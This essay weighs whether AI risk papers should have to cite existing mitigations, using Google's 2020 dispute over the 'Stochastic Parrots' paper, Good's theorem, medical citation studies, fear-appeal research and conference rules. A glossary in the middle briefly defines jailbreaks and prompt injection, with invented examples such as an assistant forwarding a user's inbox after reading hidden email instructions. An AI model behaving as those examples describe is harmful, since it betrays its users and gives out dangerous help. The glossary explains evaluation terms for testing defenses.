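# Should Risk Papers Be Required to Cite Existing Mitigations?

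## The question and the 2020 dispute at Google

A risk paper mainly claims that a technology causes or could cause some harm. Researchers have written risk papers about artificial intelligence's biased output, heavy electricity use and leaks of personal data, among other problems. A common response is that someone has already published a method that reduces the harm, or that the company running the system has built in a safeguard. A mitigation is any step that makes a harm rarer or less severe, and a mitigation claim is a statement that some measure has removed or reduced a named harm.

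Reviewers in every field ask authors for missing references, so whether a risk paper should have to cite existing mitigations is partly an ordinary question of scholarship. It becomes harder when the missing references are used as a reason to stop the paper. That happened in late 2020, when Google told a group of its researchers to withdraw a paper about language models or take their names off it. The company's head of research said one reason was that the paper neglected work on mitigations.

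### The order to withdraw

The paper was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. It is about large language models, programs that learn to predict words from huge quantities of text, and its title likens them to parrots, which repeat phrases without reference to their meaning. Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru was then co-leader, with Margaret Mitchell, of Google's Ethical AI team. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Bender and Gebru's collaboration began in September 2020, when Gebru wrote to ask whether Bender had published anything on the ethics of the new models. Bender had not. She brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. The seven of them wrote a survey of earlier findings, with no new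 experiments. It covered the energy that training consumes, bias in training data, the research that large models crowd out, and people's readiness to take fluent text as a sign of understanding.

Google had a financial interest in the subject. Its language model, BERT, helped run its search engine, and Kahn (2020) pointed out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that BERT ran best on specialized processors that only Google's cloud customers could rent.

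Gebru submitted the draft for internal review on October 7 and received approval the next day, according to Vice. She also told Jeff Dean, the head of Google research, about the draft, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, summoned her to a video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google employees by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru complained in an email to colleagues that this date had nothing to do with the conference's schedule. The full email appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

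Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to her but not send it. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru described it to her colleagues as a "privileged and confidential" document and wrote that she could not find out who had contributed to it. The public account of its contents rests on her recollection and on notes she made at the time. As Simonite reports that account, the reviewers proposed no specific edits, objected that the paper handled its topics "casually", and thought its picture too bleak. They also said that the company's own applications of the technology were all "engineered to avoid" such problems.

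Gebru sent a six-page reply and asked how she might revise the paper. On December 1 she offered to take her name off it if Google would tell her who had reviewed the work and how, and would set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. Kacholia refused and ended Gebru's employment immediately, also citing the tone of the email to colleagues. Gebru maintains that Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned. Both agree, as Fortune (2020) noted, that her departure followed the request to withdraw the paper.

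### Dean's reasons and the replies to them

Dean wrote to his staff on December 3 that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much ...". As examples, he said that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research that showed much greater efficiencies, and that it raised concerns about bias but took no account of recent research on mitigating it. He named no particular study in either case.

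He also had a procedural complaint. Google required two weeks for this kind of review, but the authors shared the paper one day before their deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Gebru's supporters inside the company responded with data on internal reviews, reported by Vice, in which most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. Those figures come from one side of a labor dispute. If they are right, Google seldom enforced the two-week rule, so its enforcement here looks selective, although the authors did not follow the rule.

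The objection about references drew more surprise. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. This was one person's experience, and The Verge Today (2020) reported that Google also had a separate review for papers on sensitive topics. Still, many AI researchers were also puzzled, because authors normally resolve complaints about citations by adding some.

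Bender seemed willing to do that. A reporter who obtained the draft for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* counted 128 references, a long list for the field. The reporter also found mentions of work on shrinking models and measuring their bias, along with an argument that this work had not gone far enough. Bender said that such a broad survey had needed the whole group of authors, and added, "I'm very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including." The 128 references could still have left out the ones Dean had in mind, but her reply makes it hard to see the missing citations alone as the obstacle.

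The authors had submitted the paper to a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which accepted it. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reported the acceptance at the start of February, and the paper was published in March. The outside reviewers evidently did not consider any gaps in the references serious enough to reject the paper, but that does not show there were no gaps. The published version has 158 references, thirty more than the draft the reporter saw. It lists four names, including the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, the work had seven authors, and their employer required some of them to remove their names.

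Google held an internal inquiry into the dispute. When it ended, Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter more sensitively. NDTV reported that he also set out a plan to clarify how Google approves papers for outside publication.

### What the published paper contains on mitigation

The 2021 text is a revision, so it cannot establish what the draft lacked when Google's reviewers read it. It does show how the paper treated mitigation once its authors had the chance to answer the criticism, and that treatment differs between Dean's two examples.

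Bender and colleagues cite a good deal of work on efficiency. They describe a trend toward smaller models and name the main techniques, including knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Dean co-authored one of the works they cite for distillation. Their table of models includes DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT with 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They grant that these smaller models match the original's performance and sometimes exceed it, but reply that developers still need large amounts of data and computing power to hold the big model and then reduce it.

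They also mention renewable energy, carbon offsets, tools for tracking energy use, and the advice to run experiments where electricity is cleaner. They note that a model that costs a lot to train may still be the better choice if it is cheap to run, because in commercial use the running costs can outweigh the training costs. All of this is discussion of mitigation. The section's most striking figure, from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, is 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide for training one model together with an automated search for its best design, against about 5 tons a year for an average person. The section gives no later estimate alongside it. A reader learns that more efficient methods exist but not how much they would change the 284 tons, so Dean's complaint still has some force on that narrower point, whatever later measurements showed.

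Bender and colleagues cover mitigations for bias less thoroughly. They examine filtering, the removal of harmful text before training. The builders of one large web dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues accept that this may remove pornography and some hate speech, but argue that it also removes pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves, because those communities use some of the listed words. They also consider fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, as a way to keep a model current with changing social views, and think it would need thoughtful curation to succeed.

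"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" spends longer on the limits of audits. Automated tools that score text for toxicity can give worse scores to sentences that merely mention a marginalized group, and an auditor has to know in advance which groups to test for. These are serious points about measuring bias. But the paper contains very little about how to reduce bias in a model that has already been trained, and on this point Dean's objection fits the published text fairly well. Because he named no studies, nobody outside Google can check whether the ones he had in mind would have changed the argument.

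The paper also proposes mitigations of its own. It recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document. It also recommends holding a "pre-mortem" before building a system, in which the team imagines that its project has failed and works back to the causes. The authors raise the possibility of watermarks that would make machine-written text detectable. Both sides of the dispute therefore saw a role for mitigation. The authors favored careful work before training, while Dean pointed to technical improvements in the models themselves.

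### Three demands

Google's objections contained three different demands, and the argument that followed seldom kept them apart.

One demand is that authors who describe a harm cite the work that aims to reduce it. This takes a few sentences, and authors can still say that the work falls short. The passage on distillation fully meets this demand without changing the conclusion.

Demanding that a paper revise its conclusion goes further than demanding that it add citations. If the confidential document called the picture too bleak, as Gebru recalls, its writers wanted a different judgment, and extra references would not have supplied one. Someone who makes this demand needs to show that the mitigation reduces the harm enough to matter. Bender answered a version of it when Tech Brew asked her about critics who found the paper one-sided. She said that much of the research in the area discusses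 only benefits, and that a language model is not a single application, so people can weigh its risks against its benefits only for a particular use. Her second point also applies to mitigations, since one that works in a search engine may do nothing for a chatbot.

Another demand is to hold the paper back until its authors comply. Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the Google names, but did not claim the power to suppress the text altogether, and the paper came out with some of the names gone. An employer can enforce this demand in a way that an academic reviewer usually cannot, because authors whom one conference rejects can try another, while employees who refuse an order may lose their jobs. It also matters whether the authors can comply. Dean wrote that they had received feedback explaining the decision, but Gebru says she asked what she could change and got the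 same order again.

A person can accept the demand to cite and reject the other two, which seems to have been roughly Bender's position. A person can also defend holding a paper back for reasons unrelated to mitigation, such as the missed two-week review, which would have applied equally to a paper with flawless references. The Google case is therefore an imperfect test of a citation rule, because several motives were present at once and Google never published the review that would show how much weight each one had.

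### Three meanings of "mitigated"

The word "mitigated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a paper describes a method. DistilBERT, for example, described how to derive a smaller model from BERT, but its publication did not by itself reduce any company's electricity use.

It can also mean a deployed mitigation, a measure in force in a product. For example, Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to default to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member of the Ethical AI team raised this with an engineer on the project, and after some discussion Google changed the feature to stop using gendered pronouns. Companies often describe their safeguards at this level. Google (2026), for instance, lists further training to align its models with its content policies, safety filters outside the model, and conditional instructions that steer its answers.

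The strongest meaning is that someone has tested for the harm with the measure in place and shown that the measure works in the product. For Smart Reply, this would be easy to test if the harm is using the wrong pronoun, because a feature that never uses gendered pronouns cannot choose the wrong one. If the harm is gender bias in suggested replies generally, removing gendered pronouns leaves most of it unexamined. People often disagree about whether a problem is fixed because some define the harm more broadly than others.

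Dean's email referred to research, so it supports only the claim that methods existed. The confidential document, if Gebru's notes are accurate, described Google's products as "engineered to avoid" the pitfalls. That was more relevant to a worry about real systems, but it was harder to check because the authors heard it read aloud from a document they could not keep. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone gave them test results. Even if true, a claim about Google's products could not have answered a paper about language models in general, which discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as BERT.

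### Terms for testing a mitigation

Much of the vocabulary for judging whether a mitigation works comes from computer security, where testers act as attackers. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once mitigations are in place | A filter stops 95 of 100 harmful requests; the other five get through |
| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse | A chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, then explains it when the user asks for a scene in a novel |
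| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across a whole range of forbidden requests | The same opening paragraph unlocks answers about poisons, explosives and fraud |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes | An email contains invisible text telling an AI assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so |
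| Static test | A test of a defense against a fixed list of attacks that their makers wrote without knowledge of it | A company runs 500 old jailbreaks against its new filter |
| Adaptive test | A test in which the attacker responds to the defense and keeps trying | A tester sees which words the filter blocks and rewrites the request until it passes |
| Independent test | A test by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did | A university group with no ties to the developer tests the filter |
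| Explicit bias | Bias that appears when the input names a social group | A model scores a résumé lower when it states that the applicant is a woman |
| Implicit bias | Bias that appears when the input only hints at the group, or when the task is indirect | The score drops when only the applicant's first name suggests a woman |

Testers often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request. The attack success rate is 5 percent if measured by attempts but 50 percent if measured by requests. A company could report the lower figure and a critic the higher one from the same test.

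## The case for requiring citation

A citation rule would require a risk paper to name the main published measures against the harm it describes and to explain briefly how much those measures change the risk. Dean's complaint about missing references is the best-known expression of this view, but he was objecting to one paper and did not defend a general rule. The arguments for a rule come mostly from other fields, including decision theory, clinical medicine and research on public warnings.

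### Total evidence

The most general argument is that people should judge a question on all the relevant evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this principle a requirement of inductive logic in the 1940s. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, puts the principle in terms of probability, so that a person's degrees of belief should take account of everything the person knows. A reader who has learned about a harm but not about a tested remedy for it may follow the principle fully and still misjudge the danger.

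Carnap's requirement covers only the evidence someone already has, so it gives no reason to look for more. The statistician I. J. Good gave one in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) states his result as follows: a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated Good in an unpublished note, and Torsell identifies a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

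An invented case shows how the theorem works. A hospital is deciding whether to buy a chatbot that writes letters to patients. Its managers have read that such chatbots leak personal details, and they think there is a 60 percent chance that the vendor's safeguard prevents this. Buying gains 10 units of value if the safeguard works and loses 20 if it fails, while declining is worth 0. The expected value of buying is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the managers should decline.

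Suppose the managers can first read a free test report that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the safeguard works. They will buy if the verdict is favorable and decline if it is not. The chance of a correct favorable verdict is 0.48 and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.08, so reading the report first has an expected value of 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.2. If the report were right only 55 percent of the time, even a favorable verdict would not justify buying. The managers would decline either way, so reading the report would have an expected value of zero.

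Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Let Aⱼ stand for the available acts, eₖ for the possible results of looking, P for probability and EU for expected utility. Then:

Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)

The left side is the value of picking the best act after seeing each result. The right side is the value of picking one act in advance. Someone who looks first can still pick that act, so looking cannot lower the expected value.

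Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, revises exact probabilities by the standard rule and gives up nothing to get the evidence. His theorem also requires that looking at the evidence not change the facts of the case. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. Exact probabilities are a demanding assumption too. Many readers of a risk paper could say only that a safeguard has between a 30 and a 70 percent chance of working, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for such imprecise beliefs under plausible theories of how to act on them.

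The case for a citation rule rests on the doubtful assumption that readers know how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the hospital's managers read the vendor's own assurance instead of a test report. They believe such assurances are right 80 percent of the time, but this one has only a 50 percent chance of being right. Buying after a good verdict then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = −1, so they would have done better to ignore it. A rule that brought readers more mitigation claims without indicating their quality could therefore leave some readers worse off.

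The argument also has a gap, because the theorem concerns the person making a decision and the rule would bind the person writing a paper. Supporters can respond that an author needs to search for mitigations only once, whereas if the author doesn't, every reader must do the search or go without the information. The search takes time, but page limits are hardly an obstacle. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, limits the main text of a submission to nine pages and does not count the references.

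People sometimes have good reason to set relevant evidence aside. Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between the principle of using all relevant evidence and rules against discrimination, which can require an employer to disregard an applicant's sex. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for a risk paper to leave out an existing remedy.

### Residual risk and misdirected effort

People who decide what to do about a harm need to know how much of it remains. Suppose a safety team can work on only one of two problems. The first would cause 1,000 incidents a year without mitigation, but existing measures prevent 95 percent of them, which leaves 50. The second would cause 200, and existing measures prevent only 10 percent, which leaves 180. A team that has read only the unmitigated figures will choose the first problem, where it can prevent at most 50 more incidents. Prominent figures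 can be far from the ones a decision requires. Stochastic Parrots, for example, included an emissions estimate of 284 tons that later researchers cut 88-fold.

This argument strongly supports reporting residual risk when someone has measured it, but it gives less support to a rule that only requires citations. If the measure against the first problem existed only in a published paper, all 1,000 incidents would still happen, and a team that took the citation as a sign of progress would make the opposite mistake. The unmitigated figure is also useful because it shows how much harm could result if a safeguard breaks or a company removes it.

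Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, raised a related worry in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), soon after the final version of the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared online. He objected to the question in the paper's title, whether language models can be too big, because none of the paper's concerns is really about size. A small model can learn from bad data, repeat slurs and be hard to interpret, just as a large one can. He feared that people would conclude that small models were safe. He also feared that the emphasis on size would draw researchers away from designs that are both large and efficient, such as the Switch Transformer, and toward small models that waste computation in other ways.

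A citation rule would not have answered Goldberg's objection. He pointed out that the paper already listed the Switch Transformer, and he disagreed with the lesson the authors drew from the list as a whole.

### Goldberg's charge that the paper was one-sided

Goldberg also called the paper one-sided, which sounds close to Dean's complaint. But he thought it was much better than an earlier draft he had read, wrote, "I also agree with and endorse most of the content," and urged people to read it.

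Goldberg read the paper's discussion of harms as a prescription that models should reflect the world as its authors think it ought to be, without slurs, demeaning phrases or terms like "woman doctors". He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects language as people use it. A historian who studies a society through its texts needs the ugly parts of its language, and so does software for novelists. A model that has never seen a slur will also fail to recognize one, so it will be a poor filter for abuse. Goldberg agreed with many of the authors' opinions but considered it unscientific not to mention the alternative.

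He did not complain that they had left out existing fixes. His example of the abuse filter even describes a drawback of one fix, removing offensive text from the training data. A rule written to meet his objection would require authors to discuss both existing mitigations and their drawbacks, and to say when people disagree about whether something is a harm.

In a reply beneath Goldberg's essay, one reader noted that the passage he criticized is largely conditional and describes what could follow if a model produced certain text. Goldberg had already added a note the day after publication, accepting that someone could read the passage as advice to careful users, in which case his charge of one-sidedness would not apply. Another reader objected that demanding balance only from critics would protect the majority opinion. Most research on language models at the time assumed that bigger was better,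 and nobody asked its authors to present the opposing view. A citation rule can meet that objection if it also requires papers introducing new systems to cite the known harms of similar systems.

### Citation in medicine

Medicine offers the best evidence of what happens when authors are free to overlook earlier work. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) studied reports of randomized controlled trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance. They used meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials on the same question, to identify the earlier trials that each report could have cited. If a meta-analysis combined ten trials, the report of the latest could in principle have cited the other nine.

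Robinson and Goodman found 227 meta-analyses published in 2004 that combined at least four trials each, covering 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004. For each trial, they calculated the share of its predecessors that the report cited, leaving out any published within the previous year. The median share was 21 percent. The cited trials accounted for a median of 24 percent of the participants in those earlier trials, which suggests that authors were not choosing the large trials and skipping the small ones.

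Science News' *Citation amnesia* reports that a few trials had as many as 58 earlier trials to cite. Yet the median number cited was two, and it did not rise with the number available. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and another 257 cited only one. Trials published after 2000 cited an average of 2.4, up from 1.5 before.

Karen Robinson told Medical Xpress (2011) that this was like deciding a criminal trial after hearing one witness and ignoring the other 12. She and Goodman also objected on ethical grounds, in a passage quoted in Testing Treatments' *Why did you start?* They argued that patients join a trial on the understanding that the information they provide is necessary, and that researchers with an incomplete picture of earlier work cannot promise them that.

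As its authors acknowledged, the study could not show why reports left trials out. Researchers may have considered the missing trials when they designed their own. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, added that meta-analysts tend to take an inclusive view of the literature that the people running trials might not share. Some of the uncited trials may therefore have seemed less relevant to the later authors. That could account for part of the shortfall, but it does not easily explain why authors with many more trials to choose from still cited about two.

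In *Researchers ignore past studies when conducting new ones*, Robinson argued that investigators should be required to carry out a systematic review, an organized search for all the relevant studies, and that ethics boards should check that they had done it. Some funders and journals had already introduced such requirements. The Lancet, a medical journal, requires research papers to include a panel headed "Research in context", in which the authors describe the earlier evidence and how they searched for it, what their study adds, and what all the evidence together implies.

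Requiring authors to relate their result to earlier ones is a fuller model for a citation rule than requiring a list of references. *Citation of prior research has increased in introduction and discussion sections* (Moseley, Elkins and Hoderlein, 2017) surveyed physiotherapy trials and found that more of them were citing a systematic review or a search for other evidence in their introductions, but very few integrated their own results with existing research in their discussions. Moseley and colleagues recommended stronger wording in reporting checklists and journal guidelines.

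The comparison between medical trials and AI risk papers is imperfect in two ways. First, a redundant trial exposes patients to needless risk, whereas a risk paper that repeats a known point mostly wastes its readers' time. Second, the earlier trials in Robinson and Goodman's study addressed the same question as the later ones, but a paper that shows a harm and a paper that proposes a remedy address different questions, and the second may have used another model or another definition of the harm. The medical precedent fits best when a mitigation study has measured the same harm in the same kind of system, because leaving it out is then much like leaving out an earlier trial. Robinson and Goodman's figures also suggest that omission is so common among researchers that a missing reference is weak evidence of bias.

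### Warnings that include a remedy

Supporters can also argue that readers respond better to a warning that comes with something they can do about it. Psychologists have tested this for decades with fear appeals, messages such as antismoking advertisements that try to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore a recommendation.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. Its effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. On average, people who saw a fear appeal ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to the recommended attitude, intention or behavior than people in a comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended action would work or that the audience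 could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that warnings without a remedy still moved people in the intended direction, about half as far as warnings with one. They found no sign of the backfire effect that some theorists had predicted. These results are a reason to include a remedy where one exists, but not to withhold a warning that lacks one.

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analyzed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Telling people that the remedy works was associated with a larger effect, 0.35 compared with 0.18 for fear appeals that did not address the point. Telling people that they were capable of carrying out the remedy made no detectable difference. These results give some support to a citation rule, since a reference to a successful mitigation tells readers that a remedy works.

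Most of these comparisons set one group of studies against another, so the messages could have differed in other ways. But 19 came from experiments in which the researchers themselves varied the assurance, and in those, adding it to a frightening message raised intentions and behavior by 0.79 standard deviations. The 2022 analysis reused just over half of the 2015 sample, and Dolores Albarracín was an author of both, so it was not an independent check on the earlier one.

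Applying the results to AI takes some care, because about 80 percent of the messages in the later analysis concerned health. Fear appeals about the environment, which are perhaps closer to a paper on the electricity use of language models, had an average effect of only 0.06. The remedies were also things the audience could do, such as getting vaccinated or using a condom. An engineer who reads about a better way to train a model can also act on it, but an ordinary user who reads that a company has installed a filter has nothing to do and may stop worrying.

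A further difficulty is that both analyses measured whether people moved toward what the message recommended, whereas a citation rule is supposed to help readers judge a risk accurately. A false assurance that a remedy works might persuade them just as well as a true one. Bigsby and Albarracín looked at messages that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by warning that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. These did not do significantly worse than messages that left the matter out, but there were only 17 such comparisons, and Bigsby and Albarracín drew no firm conclusion. Authors who cite a mitigation to criticize it therefore have little evidence about how readers will react.

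### What conferences ask of authors

In the influential 2018 proposal *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht and colleagues argued that peer reviewers in computer science should require authors to consider the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Authors whose work could do harm should also discuss what further technology or policy might reduce it. Hecht and his colleagues had in mind researchers who announced inventions and mentioned only the benefits. Their rule would have added discussion of risks to optimistic papers, whereas Dean wanted to add mitigations to a pessimistic one.

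NeurIPS introduced a rule of the first kind in 2020. Authors had to include a statement of broader impact "in order to provide a balanced perspective", according to the call for papers that Ofer quoted on the forum LessWrong. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified negative effects that they "should also discuss any mitigation strategies", such as restricting access to a model or publishing defenses alongside attacks. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, NeurIPS (2023) likewise asked for a discussion of how authors could mitigate any risks they had identified.

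The 2026 handbook mixes firm and gentle wording. NeurIPS makes the checklist compulsory but does not require a section on broader impacts. On mitigation, the organizers "propose some reflection and actions" to limit harmful consequences. They are firmer about security, saying that researchers whose work could open vulnerabilities should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protections. The instruction most relevant to a risk paper is that authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This gives the owner a chance to fix the flaw but does not require authors to cite existing fixes.

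The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted the NeurIPS guidelines in its 2022 *Publication Ethics* and stated that authors whose methods or data carried risks "are expected to elaborate" on possible mitigations. For 2026, ICML has asked for a thoughtful discussion of risks in papers on applications that bear directly on human rights, such as weapons, and added that authors "may also suggest" ways to mitigate those risks.

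A separate ICML rule comes closer to what critics of one-sided papers want. ICML requires position papers, which argue for a point of view, to include a section called "Alternative Views" in the main body that describes and answers at least one credible opposing position. A risk paper in this category could meet the requirement by answering the claim that its harm has been mitigated, but it could also do so by answering a different objection.

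Only the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) mentions citation directly. The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by ACL conferences, advises authors to "consider citing previous work on relevant mitigation strategies" when they discuss their work's potential risks. Authors may answer no to a question if they explain why, and reviewers may not treat that answer as grounds for rejection. But the organizers reject papers whose authors systematically give neither an answer nor a justification. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that, since the 2025 EMNLP conference, accepted papers include the completed checklist as an appendix, so readers can see the authors' answers.

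All of this wording on mitigation concerns the risks of the authors' own research. It applies naturally to a paper that presents a new jailbreak, because the jailbreak could itself do damage, but much less clearly to a survey such as the Stochastic Parrots paper, which described the dangers of systems that other people had built. None of these provisions at the three venues requires such a survey to cite existing mitigations, although a reviewer can still ask for them.

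## The case against a requirement

Opponents of a citation rule can accept most of the case for it, including that readers should hear about remedies and that careful authors mention them, and still object to making those references a condition of publication. Someone would then have to decide which references are missing and how much the omission matters. Most of the objections concern who would decide and what that person could do to the paper.

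### Deciding what is missing

Whether a reader thinks a reference is missing depends on what they think the paper should have covered. A reader who sees language models as useful tools with correctable faults will look for research on the corrections, while one who worries that the models concentrate power in a few companies will look for research on markets and labor and may regard the corrections as a side issue. Both could find the same paper badly incomplete but disagree about everything it should have added.

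A researcher writing on a statistics blog used this point against Dean within days of Gebru's departure. The blogger compared his complaint with the criticism of a recent paper on mentoring in science, which had linked the sex of researchers' senior co-authors to how often the researchers were later cited. Critics said the paper ignored earlier work on gender and citation that could explain the pattern. The blogger thought the criticism fair but saw no grounds for retraction. (The paper's authors did retract it later that month, but because of how they had measured mentorship.) The blogger argued that readers' values heavily influence which omissions they consider serious, and that anyone who calls an omission fatal because it may mislead people assumes those people cannot judge plausibility for themselves. Little research would survive if editors applied that standard consistently.

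Several commenters replied that journals and employers make such judgments all the time. One asked whether Gebru would have sent the editors of Nature a list of demands if they had rejected the paper for the same reasons. Another had a client at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention whose supervisors reviewed everything she presented or published. A third pointed out that senior investigators on large medical studies can stop any paper that uses the study's data. The blogger conceded that journal reviewers often complain about missing citations too, but doubted that a large company could apply such a standard evenly. A commenter who had worked at a similar company said public relations staff supervised its reviews and worried mainly about anything that would make the company look bad.

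The commenters were right that discretion is unavoidable. Reviewers also use it to judge whether a sample is large enough or a conclusion too strong. But the blogger's argument was about the penalty. When a reviewer points out a missing paper, the authors can cite it or explain why it changes nothing, and readers can judge the result. Readers lose the chance to compare their own values with the reviewer's if the reviewer can block publication. The argument from discretion is therefore a good reason not to block papers over omissions, but it hardly counts against asking for the references.

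### Reviewers with a stake in the outcome

Discretion is more worrying when the reviewer's employer sells the technology under discussion. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Google added a round of review that year to its usual check for trade secrets and similar problems. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including face analysis, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry, China, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

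Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges." In the draft, the authors had warned that such systems could spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results and contribute to political polarization. In the published version, they dropped this warning and wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube.

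The other two cases were a paper that softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, and one showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft of the second paper described how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed those legal risks after company reviews that ran to more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, a Google security researcher, was probably referring to this paper when he complained to colleagues about changes by company lawyers. Simonite reports that he compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in" and said that it played down the problems the paper had found.

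Google declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the same review. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, out of more than 1,000 in all. The company therefore did not suppress the whole subject, but we can't tell from that count how many of the papers had a paragraph removed before publication. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that if Google stopped papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship."

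Carlini (2025) made a similar complaint in *Career Update*, explaining that he was leaving Google DeepMind partly because getting papers approved had become much harder. He thought scientific papers should contain neither publicity nor the "linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He blamed the leadership, not his immediate managers, and chose not to give details of his internal complaints.

A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made its research vetting stricter to protect its competitive edge, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. ITdaily's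 *Gemini Above All* added that managers sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked some papers on the vulnerabilities of other companies' systems to avoid seeming "hostile". Commercial secrecy would explain much of this without any wish to hide harm, though it explains the suppression of unflattering comparisons less well.

At OpenAI, the complaints concern safety and, more recently, economics. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of highly capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025, warning in a farewell message that his team risked becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarized a WIRED investigation in which unnamed insiders said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing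 on job losses. An OpenAI spokesman denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economics work.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a point close to Dean's objection when he answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it also had to take responsibility for the outcomes. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, reports that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" and not only publish. That is a reasonable view of a company's duties, but making it a condition of publication, which Kwon did not propose, would cause the longest delays for papers about harms that nobody yet knows how to fix.

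The allegations against Meta are more serious, though they concern children's safety in virtual reality and not AI. Six researchers alleged that after Congress began scrutinizing Meta in 2021, the company used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Meta denies the allegations, The American Bazaar notes. A spokesperson defended Meta's 2023 research rules as a way to ensure "accuracy", according to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*. Dean had also appealed to the quality of the research. Outsiders cannot tell whether such an appeal is sincere unless they can see the draft and the comments on it.

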